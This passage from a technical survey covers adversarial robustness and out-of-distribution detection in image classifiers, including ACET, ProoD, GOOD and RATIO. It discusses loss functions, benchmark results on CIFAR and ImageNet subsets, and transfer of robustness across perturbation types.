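ACET is a defence against an attacker who starts with an outlier and tries to make the network confident about it. It doesn't guarantee correct labels under attack. Its loss uses labelled images only in unaltered form, so the training doesn't stop a small change to a picture of a frog from making the network label it a ship. RATIO therefore adds adversarial training on the labelled images.

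An attacker can also make a familiar image look unfamiliar, so that the system wrongly rejects it. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small network that has two inputs, two classes and two regions of outliers. Training on attacked outliers protected the network only against outliers disguised as class members, while training on attacked class members protected it only against class members disguised as outliers. Only training on both protected against both attacks, although a perfect solution existed in every case.

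In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) defend the narrower aim of robustness only around outliers. An outlier is by definition far from every class in meaning, so an imperceptible change should never make it acceptable. An altered class image may itself be highly unusual, and a system could reasonably treat it as an outlier. Robustness on class images also lowers accuracy on clean images, which discourages people from using it. This argument is good where rejection does little harm, for example if a person then checks the image, but weaker where a false rejection is harmful. It also does not help with attacked images that the network accepts under the wrong label.

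Attacked images often pass when confidence is the only check. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports results for 14 networks under a PGD attack. The attack made the networks very confident in the wrong class, so the AUC of confidence for separating clean from attacked images was 0.370 at a radius of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255.

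### Stronger attacks on ACET

Even the protection that ACET offers is uncertain, because outliers are difficult to attack properly. ACET trains the network to give the same low confidence throughout a ball, so the gradient there can be exactly zero, which is an extreme case of gradient masking. In the *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data”*, Hein and colleagues describe a sign of this problem in their CIFAR-100 networks, where the attack on noise either reached 100% confidence or made no progress.

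Two later evaluations of ACET on CIFAR-10 reached very different results. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it on photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images and replaced its loss with that of outlier exposure, which worked better. They attacked it with transfer attacks and with 500 steps of Auto-PGD from five starting points. Meinke and colleagues trained it on photographs from OpenImages and used a wider range of attacks. They ran Auto-PGD, Square Attack, and PGD starting from several random points, from slightly noisy copies of the image and from a copy moved towards grey.

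Both studies used a radius of 0.01 and reported the adversarial AUC, which is the AUC after the strongest attack on each outlier. It is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC, as robust accuracy is on worst-case accuracy.

| Outliers | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Meinke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.745 | 0.040 |
| SVHN | 0.880 | 0.046 |
| Classrooms | 0.912 | 0.037 |
| Noise (uniform; blurred) | 0.989 | 0.402 |

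Besides different attacks, Meinke and colleagues used a different network and different training code, and found that training sometimes produced almost no robustness. They did not publish new attacks on the exact networks in the first column, so those networks may really have been more robust. The second column still shows that ACET training can produce a network with good clean results and almost no protection. Without an attack, the same network separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUC of 0.993.

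With photographs as outliers, ACET also lost its advantage in clean accuracy. Meinke and colleagues measured 93.43% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training, and 73.02% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.38%. This is consistent with the explanation of why noise outliers reduce accuracy so little, although their radius was 30 times smaller than the original.

### Certified low confidence: CCU, GOOD and ProoD

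Attacks give only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC, so several methods try to prove that confidence stays low around an outlier. The guaranteed AUC uses the proven upper bound on confidence in the ball around each outlier, which makes it a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. ACET comes with no proof, so its guaranteed AUC is zero.

Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which Meinke and Hein published in 2020, adds two density models to an ordinary classifier. One estimates how likely an input x is among class images, p(x|in), and the other how likely it is among outliers, p(x|out). The probability of class y becomes

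p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) · p(x|in) + (1/K) · p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + p(x|out)]

Far from the data, the outlier density dominates and every class gets a probability close to 1/K. This solves the problem in the theorem, because the output is no longer the softmax of a ReLU network alone. CCU also bounds the confidence around an input, but the bound uses a distance that depends on how the training data vary. Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated how large a ball in this distance must be to contain an l-infinity cube. The ball had to be so large that the bound was useless even on uniform noise. On outliers from CIFAR-100, attacks at a radius of 0.01 reduced CCU's AUC from 0.930 to 0.233.

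Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), works directly with l-infinity balls. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), the technique behind ACERT, to bound how far any class score can exceed any other within the ball. For example, if no class in a ten-class network can lead another by more than 0.5, the confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or about 15.5%. Training reduces the largest of these bounds for each outlier. The confidence of one GOOD network for CIFAR-10 was provably below 22.7% throughout a ball of radius 0.01 around a photograph of a chimpanzee.

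GOOD works very well when the outliers differ clearly from the classes. With house numbers as the classes and a radius of 0.03, its guaranteed AUC was at least 0.973 on every set of outliers in the main results, and its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. CIFAR-10 was harder because 80 Million Tiny Images still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering, so requiring low confidence around every outlier also lowered confidence on images of those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the bound only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that were easiest to certify, and penalised only the unaltered image for the rest. On CIFAR-100 outliers, this raised the AUC without an attack from 0.700 to 0.856, but lowered the guaranteed AUC from 0.542 to 0.423.

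ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, separates the two tasks. A small network d, trained with IBP, estimates the probability that an input belongs to any of the classes. A separate classifier of any size then chooses among them:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · d(x) + (1/K) · (1 − d(x))

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, so the confidence throughout a ball is at most

(K − 1)/K · (highest d in the ball) + 1/K

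With ten classes, if IBP shows that d stays below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 28%. An attacker may make the large classifier 99.99% certain that a chair is a frog, but the small network still limits the final confidence.

Meinke and colleagues also require the weights in the last layer of the small network to be negative. The values entering that layer come from ReLU functions, so they are never negative. If at least one of them grows as the input moves away from the data, the layer's output falls without limit. Then d approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. This reverses the outcome of the original theorem, under a mild condition that held whenever they checked it.

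The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers and a radius of 0.01. ATOM is a later relative of ACET that adds an extra class for outliers. GOOD has a different architecture from the other networks.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AUC without attack | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
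| ACET | 93.43% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of ordinary training, and its true worst-case AUC on these outliers must lie between 0.533 and 0.541. GOOD's range is much wider, from 0.434 to 0.768, so it could be better or worse than ProoD.

The guarantees are still modest. On CIFAR-100 outliers, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is only 0.461, below the 0.5 of a random ordering. Deployed systems also need a threshold for rejecting inputs. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee about how many attacked outliers would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of class images.

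### Robust outlier detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly train against attacks on both class images and outliers. HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, extends TRADES to outliers. For class images, it keeps the two TRADES terms, which reward correct answers and stable outputs. For outliers, it replaces the correct answer with equal probabilities for all classes. To limit the loss of clean accuracy, it also trains on class images with twice the usual perturbation, using labels from an ordinary network.

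The table gives AUCs for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 PGD steps at a radius of 8/255 and did not test ACET itself.

| Method | No attack | Class images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.906 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.914 | 0.033 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| TRADES | 0.717 | 0.573 | 0.586 | 0.445 |
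| HALO | 0.834 | 0.669 | 0.675 | 0.489 |

ATOM shows the weakness of protecting only the outliers. Its AUC is close to 0.5 when the attacker alters the outliers and almost zero when the attacker alters the class images instead. TRADES, which is trained without outliers, is more robust than ATOM in every attacked column. HALO does better than all of them under attack, but when both kinds of image are attacked, its AUC also falls to about chance level on this difficult pair of datasets.

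The figures measured under attack may be too high. Meinke and colleagues found an adversarial AUC of only 0.217 for ATOM on the same pair of datasets, at less than a third of the radius. A smaller radius should give a higher AUC for the same network. The gap could be due to the different training data of the two ATOM networks or to the wider range of attacks that Meinke and colleagues used.

*RODEO* (2025) trains on outliers adapted to the data, and reports much better detection than earlier methods under several strong attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) uses no outlier data. Its method, SaGD, trains on attacked class images and detects outliers by their distance from the training images in the network's internal features.

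Li and colleagues conclude that ACET and CCU do not withstand attacks. At a threshold that accepts 95% of class images, both methods accepted on average more than 60% of outliers with CIFAR-10 as the classes, and more than 80% with CIFAR-100. SaGD accepted 27.68% and about 50%, respectively. However, the attacks came from a standard toolbox and ran for only ten steps. On CIFAR-100, SaGD accepted 50.89% of outliers without an attack and 48.31% under PGD. A proper attack on the detector should never make detection easier, because the attacker could always leave the images unchanged. SaGD's results are therefore little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who knew how it worked.

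*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a detector that checks whether a network's prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Against PGD that did not target the detector, the AUC for separating clean from attacked images was 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. When the attack also made the predictions on its images stable under slight changes, the AUC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, although the attack then changed the predicted class less often.

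## RATIO: adversarial training on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together

RATIO combines in one loss ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered class images, and ACET, which uses altered outliers. Augustin and colleagues designed it to make a network accurate, resistant to small changes in its inputs, and low in confidence on images that show none of its classes. Radii in this section are in the l2 norm unless stated otherwise.

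### The loss and its two radii

RATIO chooses the network's weights θ by solving

min_θ E_in[ max_{‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_i} L(f_θ(z), y) ] + λ · E_out[ max_{‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_o} L(f_θ(z), u) ]

E_in is the average over class images x with labels y, and E_out is the average over outliers. The radii around class images and outliers are ε_i and ε_o. The target u gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Training searches around each class image for the point where the network does worst on the correct label, and around each outlier for the point where the output is furthest from equal probabilities. The weight λ is the number of outliers the designer expects for each class image once the network is in use. Augustin and colleagues put 128 class images and 128 outliers in every batch, which corresponds to λ = 1.

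The loss for an outlier is the average of −ln p_k over all K classes. Suppose that, after an attack, the classifier gives a picture of a frog a 60% probability of being a frog, and gives a photograph of a chair 91% for frog and 1% for each of the other nine classes. The frog adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. The chair adds −(ln 0.91 + 9 × ln 0.01)/10, or 4.15. The chair's loss is lowest when all ten classes have equal probability, where it is ln 10, or 2.30, so training can reduce it by at most 1.85.

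The original ACET loss used the logarithm of the confidence, which is −0.09 for this chair and can never exceed zero. Augustin and colleagues found it harder to optimise than the cross-entropy version, probably because its gradient with respect to the class scores shrinks as confidence approaches 100%. The corrections are therefore weakest for the outliers on which the network is most overconfident. Augustin and colleagues also use the cross-entropy version for their ACET networks.

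Setting λ or a radius to zero turns RATIO into a simpler method:

| λ | ε_i | ε_o | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not used | Ordinary training |
| 0 | above 0 | not used | Adversarial training |
| above 0 | 0 | 0 | Outlier exposure |
| above 0 | 0 | above 0 | ACET |
| above 0 | above 0 | 0 | Adversarial training with unaltered outliers |
| above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | RATIO |

Augustin and colleagues trained networks with every method in the table except adversarial training with unaltered outliers, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of attacking the outliers from the effect of adding them to adversarial training.

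The RATIO experiments on small-image datasets used an ε_o of 1.0 and an ε_i of 0.25 or 0.5. The number in RATIO-0.25 is ε_i, the radius around class images, and AT-0.25 is adversarial training at that radius without outliers. A change of length 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each of its 3072 values by 1/√3072, or about 4.6/255. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images.

The search around class images takes seven PGD steps and maximises the margin. With so few steps, maximising the margin found points with a higher cross-entropy than maximising the cross-entropy directly. The ball around an outlier is larger, so the search there starts with 20 steps and increases to 40 during training. If each search step and the final update count as one forward and one backward pass each, a RATIO batch takes about four to six times as much computation as an adversarial training batch.

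### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack for three threat models, and the adversarial AUC. To measure the AUC, Augustin and colleagues attacked outliers at a radius of 1.0 and averaged the results over six sets, including house numbers, classrooms and noise.

| Method | Clean | l2, 0.5 | l2, 1.0 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Adversarial AUC |
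|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.7% | 15.0% | 12.7% | 0.819 |
| AT-0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 20.8% | 14.3% | 0.420 |
| AT-0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% | 0.574 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 34.2% | 29.2% | 0.843 |
| RATIO-0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% | 0.836 |

When training without outliers, doubling the radius around class images lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 5 points at a test radius of 0.5 and 17 points at 1.0. With outliers, the effects are smaller, with clean accuracy falling by 2.4 points and robust accuracy rising by 3 and 10 points. Doubling the radius hardly changes RATIO's adversarial AUC.

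With a fixed training radius of 0.25, adding the outlier term lowers clean accuracy by half a point but raises robust accuracy by 5 points at a test radius of 0.5 and by 13 points at 1.0. It also raises the adversarial AUC from 0.420 to 0.843. With a fixed training radius of 0.5, the term raises clean accuracy by 0.3 points, robust accuracy by 3 and 6 points at the same two test radii, and the adversarial AUC from 0.574 to 0.836.

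RATIO-0.25 is as robust as AT-0.5 at a test radius of 0.5 and has 2.7 points more clean accuracy, so Augustin and colleagues recommend it for CIFAR-10. But its robust accuracy is four points lower than AT-0.5's at a test radius of 1.0, and 1.4 points lower under l-infinity attacks. Someone who expects attacks larger than 0.5 would still gain from the larger training radius, and RATIO-0.5 is more robust than AT-0.5 in every column.

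Training at the larger l2 radius also improves robustness to l-infinity attacks, which the network did not train on. The gain is 16 points without outliers and 8.5 points with them. The corners of the l-infinity cube lie well outside both l2 training balls around a class image.

Augustin and colleagues also compared RATIO-0.5 with two TRADES networks trained at a radius of 0.5. One used TRADES's published settings and had 86.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 68.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 43.8% at 1.0. The other used the RATIO networks' settings and reached 90.9%, 71.0% and 39.5% on the same measures. RATIO-0.5 beat both networks on all three measures, but it led the first by only 0.3 points at a radius of 1.0 and the second by only 0.2 points in clean accuracy.

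Its 73.3% was a record at a radius of 0.5. Gowal, Qin and colleagues passed it in the same year, using much larger networks.

The ACET row is not a like-for-like comparison because the ACET network has 18 layers and the others have 50. Augustin and colleagues also chose when to stop adversarial training by measuring robust accuracy on the test images, which makes the results slightly optimistic. The adversarial AUC is less certain than the robust accuracies because it comes from Auto-PGD alone, with 100 steps and five random starts. Gradient attacks can fail badly on networks trained to have a flat output around outliers, as they did with ACET. A wider set of attacks might give a much lower value, so 0.843 is only an upper bound.

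### Confidence after training on outliers

RATIO makes the network's confidence too low on the kinds of images it is meant to classify. Augustin and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network has 60% confidence on a group of images and classifies 85% of them correctly, the gap for that group is 25 percentage points.

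On a separate validation set for CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 26.1 points for RATIO-0.25 and 4.3 for AT-0.25. Dividing RATIO-0.25's class scores by a temperature of 0.43 reduced its error to 4.6. This correction changes no predictions and has little effect on the AUC.

The caution suits RATIO's training data, half of which has no correct class. Augustin and colleagues also tested the uncorrected networks on an equal mixture of CIFAR-10 images and outliers with random labels. On this mixture, RATIO-0.25 had an error of 6.6 points and AT-0.5 had 24.2. Which network's confidence is more accurate therefore depends on how many outliers it will receive, and a designer who corrects the temperature on class images alone assumes there will be few.

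### Results on other datasets

The benefit of the outlier term varies between datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog and frog. Its images are seven times as wide and high as CIFAR-10's, and Augustin and colleagues made every radius seven times as large, which keeps the average change per value the same. The radii are 1.75 and 3.5 around class images and 7.0 around outliers, which come from the remaining ImageNet classes.

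Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. The test radius is 0.5 for SVHN and CIFAR-100 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Dataset | AT, smaller radius | RATIO, smaller radius | AT, larger radius | RATIO, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.7% / 63.2% | 96.8% / 65.0% | 94.4% / 68.6% | 94.3% / 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% / 37.3% | 74.4% / 42.4% | 70.6% / 43.2% | 69.2% / 45.6% |
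| Restricted ImageNet | 95.5% / 36.7% | 95.5% / 43.0% | 93.5% / 47.7% | 93.9% / 49.2% |

On SVHN, the outlier term adds less than two points of robust accuracy on class images at the smaller radius and almost nothing at the larger one. Augustin and colleagues suggest that general photographs look so unlike house numbers that the network can easily tell them apart without learning much about house numbers. The term still serves its main purpose, raising the adversarial AUC from about 0.5 to 0.975 at both radii.

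On CIFAR-100, RATIO has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training but 1.4 points less clean accuracy at each radius. RATIO with the smaller radius is again close to adversarial training with the larger one, with 3.8 points more clean accuracy and 0.8 points less robust accuracy. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) tested the same combination on a classifier that models each class separately. It reports that, for one of these class models, adding adversarial training on class images to adversarial training on outliers improved performance under attack but reduced it on unaltered images.

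The comparison on Restricted ImageNet is less precise. Every reported robust accuracy is a multiple of 1/512, so Augustin and colleagues probably attacked only 512 images, although they describe using the full test set. RATIO's lead of 1.6 points at the larger radius would then amount to eight images, too few to show a real difference. Its lead of six points at the smaller radius is more convincing. On CIFAR-10, RATIO with the smaller radius matched adversarial training with the larger one, but here it does not. Augustin and colleagues also changed the training for this dataset, adding unaltered class images to the batches for both methods because the RATIO networks had at first lost more clean accuracy than expected.

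### ACET's failed training runs

Augustin and colleagues could not train a 50-layer ACET network on CIFAR-10 with the settings they used for RATIO. A 20-step search was often too weak to find the most confident point around an outlier, so the network gradually became less robust during training. Increasing the search to 40 steps did not help, and the runs repeatedly ended with an average confidence of about 10% on CIFAR-10 test images, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Augustin and colleagues instead succeeded with an 18-layer network and a shorter schedule.

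On CIFAR-100, they tried training ACET with both network sizes, several search schedules and different data augmentations. In every run, the search stopped finding high-confidence points around outliers and the finished network was not robust there, so they left ACET out of their CIFAR-100 results.

RATIO uses the same outlier loss but trained without these problems on every dataset. Adversarial training on class images seems to stabilise it, perhaps because attacks on those images keep the network's gradients informative, which would also help the search around outliers. Augustin and colleagues did not test this explanation or establish another.

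ACET's robustness on class images is also unreliable. ACET never trains on altered class images, so any robustness on them is a side effect. Its robust accuracy is 52.7% on CIFAR-10 and 28.8% on SVHN. On Restricted ImageNet it is only 6% at a radius of 3.5, although clean accuracy is 96.2%. The adversarial AUC there is 0.875, so the network can be robust around outliers and still fail on almost every attacked class image.

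### Why outliers improve robustness on class images

Augustin and colleagues offer two reasons why training on unlabelled outlier images could help a network keep the right label on other images. First, training around outliers teaches the network to ignore spurious features, such as faint textures that an attacker can add, and this carries over to class images. Second, RATIO sees more images. Both of its loss terms train the network to keep its output constant within a ball around each image, so the outliers act as additional training data. In support of this, they report that RATIO's robustness peaked at the end of training, whereas adversarial training showed the usual robust overfitting.

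Results for outlier exposure are evidence against the simplest version of the alternative explanation, that any additional data would have the same effect. Outlier exposure trains on the same photographs as ACET but doesn't attack them, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.0% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 52.7% for ACET. Neither method trains on altered class images. The difference in network size is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the attacks on the outliers must produce most of ACET's robustness. However, this comparison doesn't show how much those attacks matter when the class images are also attacked, as in RATIO.

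Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, developed a method that they call practically identical to RATIO, and analysed it with a model similar to the earlier Gaussian example. Class images have one strong feature and many weak ones. Outliers lack the strong feature on average, but their weak features have a mean of η in a direction unrelated to any real class. An attacker can shift each feature by a. If the network trains on attacked outliers with equal probabilities as the target, the expected gradients are approximately

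- (η + a)/2 for the weight of each weak feature
- a/2 for the weight of the strong feature, once that weight is positive

Each update moves the weights against the gradient, which shrinks all of them, but those on weak features shrink faster. Adversarial training on class images then keeps the strong feature's weight from disappearing. This matches the account of spurious features if outliers share the class images' weak features and lack their strong ones.

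Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255. They used the same batch size and number of updates with and without outliers, so the networks trained with outliers received only half as many class images.

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.48% | 49.92% | 48.29% |
| Adversarial training with outliers | 86.63% | 56.77% | 49.98% |
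| TRADES | 85.24% | 55.69% | 52.83% |
| TRADES with outliers | 86.76% | 59.66% | 54.63% |

Training with outliers raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 or 1.8 points. Measured with PGD, the gain for standard adversarial training would appear to be seven points. When Lee and colleagues gave the outlier term five times the weight, accuracy under PGD rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, but accuracy under the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 52.65% to 51.24%. They think outliers contain few of the features that the stronger attack exploits. PGD may also miss more of the adversarial examples that exist for networks trained with outliers.

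The gains in RATIO's own experiments are larger and were already measured with AutoAttack. RATIO added outliers to full batches of class images instead of replacing half the images with outliers, and it searched a larger ball around the outliers than around the class images. Lee and colleagues used equal radii, a different norm and a different network. Any of these differences could account for the larger gains.

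Unrelated outliers also helped in their experiments. With house numbers, cartoon characters or fashion products as the outliers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 51.11% to between 51.70% and 52.21%. The fashion products, photographed against plain backgrounds, helped least. These gains of about one percentage point or less fit the idea that very different images share some weak features, and that complex images share more of them.

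But additional class images can also help, even when they are very poor. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew 100,000 extremely blurred images from each. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 0.93 points when these images made up a fifth of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half. Better images helped much more. With images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, the best network reached 66.10% robust accuracy, about nine points above the previous record without external data.

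Almost any additional images may therefore add about a point of robust accuracy, more than half of what Lee and colleagues gained from outliers. Realistic class images add far more. This weakens the case that outliers have a special effect on class-image robustness, but does not rule out such an effect, because outliers need no labels and work in a different way. A direct test would train the same network with attacked outliers, with unaltered outliers and with an equal number of additional class images, using the same amount of computation each time.

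RATIO improves the adversarial AUC because its outlier term directly trains the model to have low confidence around outliers, which additional class images would not do.

Outliers can also reduce clean accuracy when the classes are hard to tell apart. On small images of ten dog breeds, Lee and colleagues found that outliers lowered clean accuracy from 53.64% to 48.24% but raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 14.81% to 17.1%. They conclude that outliers help a network that overfits but hinder one that already has too few useful features. On CIFAR-100, outliers raised the clean accuracy of their TRADES network from 58.84% to 63.07%, so having many classes is not enough to cause the problem. RATIO's drop in clean accuracy on that dataset may therefore come from its particular settings.

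### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The outliers in RATIO's CIFAR and SVHN experiments came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available from its source. The dataset dates from 2006, and its creators built it by automatically searching the web for more than 53,000 nouns. In the summer of 2020, researchers found racist and sexist labels in it, as well as pornographic images taken without consent, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

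The creators, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, took it offline that week. They explained that the collection was too large, and its images too small, for people to check by hand (The Next Web, 2020). They asked other researchers to delete their copies and said the dataset would not return, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*.

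Researchers who respect this request cannot repeat the CIFAR and SVHN experiments exactly, but the Restricted ImageNet experiments are unaffected. Meinke and colleagues later used OpenImages as the source of outliers for ACET. The same dataset would work for RATIO, although the results could differ. When the aim is only robust accuracy, generated images of the classes, as used by Gowal and colleagues, can replace outside photographs, but they do not provide outliers.

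### Visual counterfactuals and the limit on the radius

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to an input that would alter the decision, such as how an X-ray would have to look for a different diagnosis. Augustin and colleagues make visual counterfactuals by looking for the image within a chosen distance that the network most confidently assigns to a target class t:

x^(t) = argmax_{‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε} p_t(z)

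Here p_t(z) is the probability of class t, and z must be a valid image. The search is the same as in an attack that aims for one particular class, but the resulting image looks different.

For an ordinary network, the changed picture looks like the original with noise. In one example, an ordinary network gives a picture a 63% probability of being a car and 36% of being a ship. A change of length 0.5 can raise either probability to 100% without adding features of either. Such faint changes do not work on a robust network, so the search has to add features the network uses to identify the class. On CIFAR-10, these include pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

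RATIO-0.25 and AT-0.5 produce similar counterfactuals around class images but differ more around outliers. There, adversarially trained networks often become confident before any feature of the class is visible, while RATIO's confidence usually rises only as the features appear. Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye, but they also plotted average confidence against attack radius, and RATIO and ACET stayed less confident than the other networks around outliers.

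The quality of the counterfactuals depends on more than robustness on class images. On SVHN, AT-0.25 has more than twice ACET's robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but it produces worse digits with more artefacts.

Counterfactuals can also expose what a network has learned by mistake. When the target is "fish", the Restricted ImageNet networks sometimes add a person to the picture, because many training photographs of fish show an angler with the catch. Other counterfactuals explain little, such as when a car and a truck look almost the same but the network's confidence moves from one class to the other. On CIFAR-100, counterfactuals for the classes girl, woman, boy and man are often meaningless distortions. This may be because the outlier photographs contain many people, so RATIO learns to have low confidence near those photographs. RATIO and every other network in the comparison can also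 reach high confidence when hardly any features are visible.

On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, features of the target class already appear at a radius of 1.0, so Augustin and colleagues doubt that training should enforce robustness beyond this radius. An l2 change of length 1.0 can move a hundred values by a tenth of their range, enough to sketch a small feature if the values are close together. An image with such a feature is within that distance of the original, regardless of which network is used to find it, and adversarial training at a larger radius would require the network to give it the original label.

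RATIO's outlier radius, ε_o = 1.0, already reaches this limit. If the ball around an outlier contains an image with clear frog features, the outlier term trains the network to have low confidence in "frog" on that image.

A feature of another class can appear in an image without changing the true class. A dog with faint cat's ears may still look like a dog to most people, in which case the original label is still right. Finding where the class changes requires people to judge the altered images. The limit also depends on the norm, so the l2 limit of 1.0 does not carry over to l-infinity training. A change of 8/255 to every value has an l2 norm above 1.0, but it is spread so thinly that no part of the image changes much.

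## Robustness to other norms and to perturbations not seen in training

An attacker can use a kind of change that a network was not trained on, such as one that is small in a different norm, or one that warps the picture or covers it in fog. Cameras and bad weather also alter images. To find out whether a larger training radius helps in these cases, researchers must train networks at several radii and test them all with the same unfamiliar change. Robustness might keep rising with the training radius, or it might peak and then fall.

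### Other norms in the Gaussian example

The invented Gaussian example from the section on fixed-radius training had one strong feature and 100 weak ones, and a formula gave the best classifier for each l-infinity training radius. Attackers can also target these classifiers in other norms. An l2 attacker with radius a does the most damage by moving the input directly against the weights, which lowers the total by a · ‖w‖_2. An l1 attacker with the same radius changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, which lowers the total by a · max|w_i|. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

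| l-infinity training radius | No attack | l2 attack of 0.5 | l1 attack of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 80.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% |

For example, the total for the classifier trained at 0.05 has a mean of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 1.074. The l1 attack lowers the mean by 0.95 to 0.5, so the accuracy is Φ(0.5/1.074), or 67.9%.

Robustness to l1 and l2 attacks falls as the training radius grows, but for different reasons. The standard deviation of the total is ‖w‖_2, so the l2 attack subtracts 0.5 from the ratio of mean to standard deviation for every classifier. Classifiers therefore rank in the same order under l2 attack as on unaltered inputs, and l-infinity training can only reduce l2 robustness. Robustness to l1 attacks falls more steeply because training at 0.1 puts all the weight on the strong feature, which an l1 attacker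 can move most easily.

The example proves only that a fall can happen. Without any adversarial training, its classifier keeps 82% accuracy under the l2 attack, whereas ordinary image networks often drop to almost zero. These networks therefore have much more to gain from any training that makes them less sensitive to small changes.

### Transfer between kinds of perturbation

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at different radii and tested each network on other attacks. Their attacks covered the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms, as well as JPEG and elastic changes to the picture. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, and the elastic attack warps the picture by shifting neighbouring pixels together.

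For each kind of attack, they trained networks against six or seven attack sizes, each twice the last, then tested every network against every kind of attack at every size. During training, they drew each attack's size at random between zero and a maximum, so "training radius" here means that maximum. Each attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class.

Elastic training caused the clearest decline. At sizes of 4 and above, it generally raised accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against every other kind. Kang and colleagues point out that a test at a single size could not have revealed this. They also warn that a poorly chosen range of sizes can make one attack look stronger than another, so they drew only conclusions that did not depend on how sizes correspond across attacks.

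*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by the same researchers, measures transfer more precisely. A network's score against an attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack sizes, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved at the same sizes. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as networks trained against that attack. For l-infinity attacks, the best accuracies ranged from 84.6% at 1/255 to 12.9% at 32/255 and averaged 60.5%. An ordinary network scored 7.3, which corresponds to an average accuracy of 4.4%.

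The table shows how training against l1 and elastic attacks affected robustness to l-infinity attacks. Elastic attack sizes are in pixels, measured before the smoothing that makes neighbouring pixels move together.

| Training attack and size | Score against the training attack | Score against l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| l1, 300 | 70 | 50 |
| l1, 600 | 81 | 54 |
| l1, 1,200 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 |
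| Elastic, 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 |

For both l1 and elastic training, using larger perturbations improves robustness to the attack used in training. As the perturbations grow, robustness to l-infinity attacks rises with l1 training but falls with elastic training. Even so, the network trained on the largest elastic perturbations in the table is far more robust to l-infinity attacks than the ordinary network.

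### Unforeseen attacks

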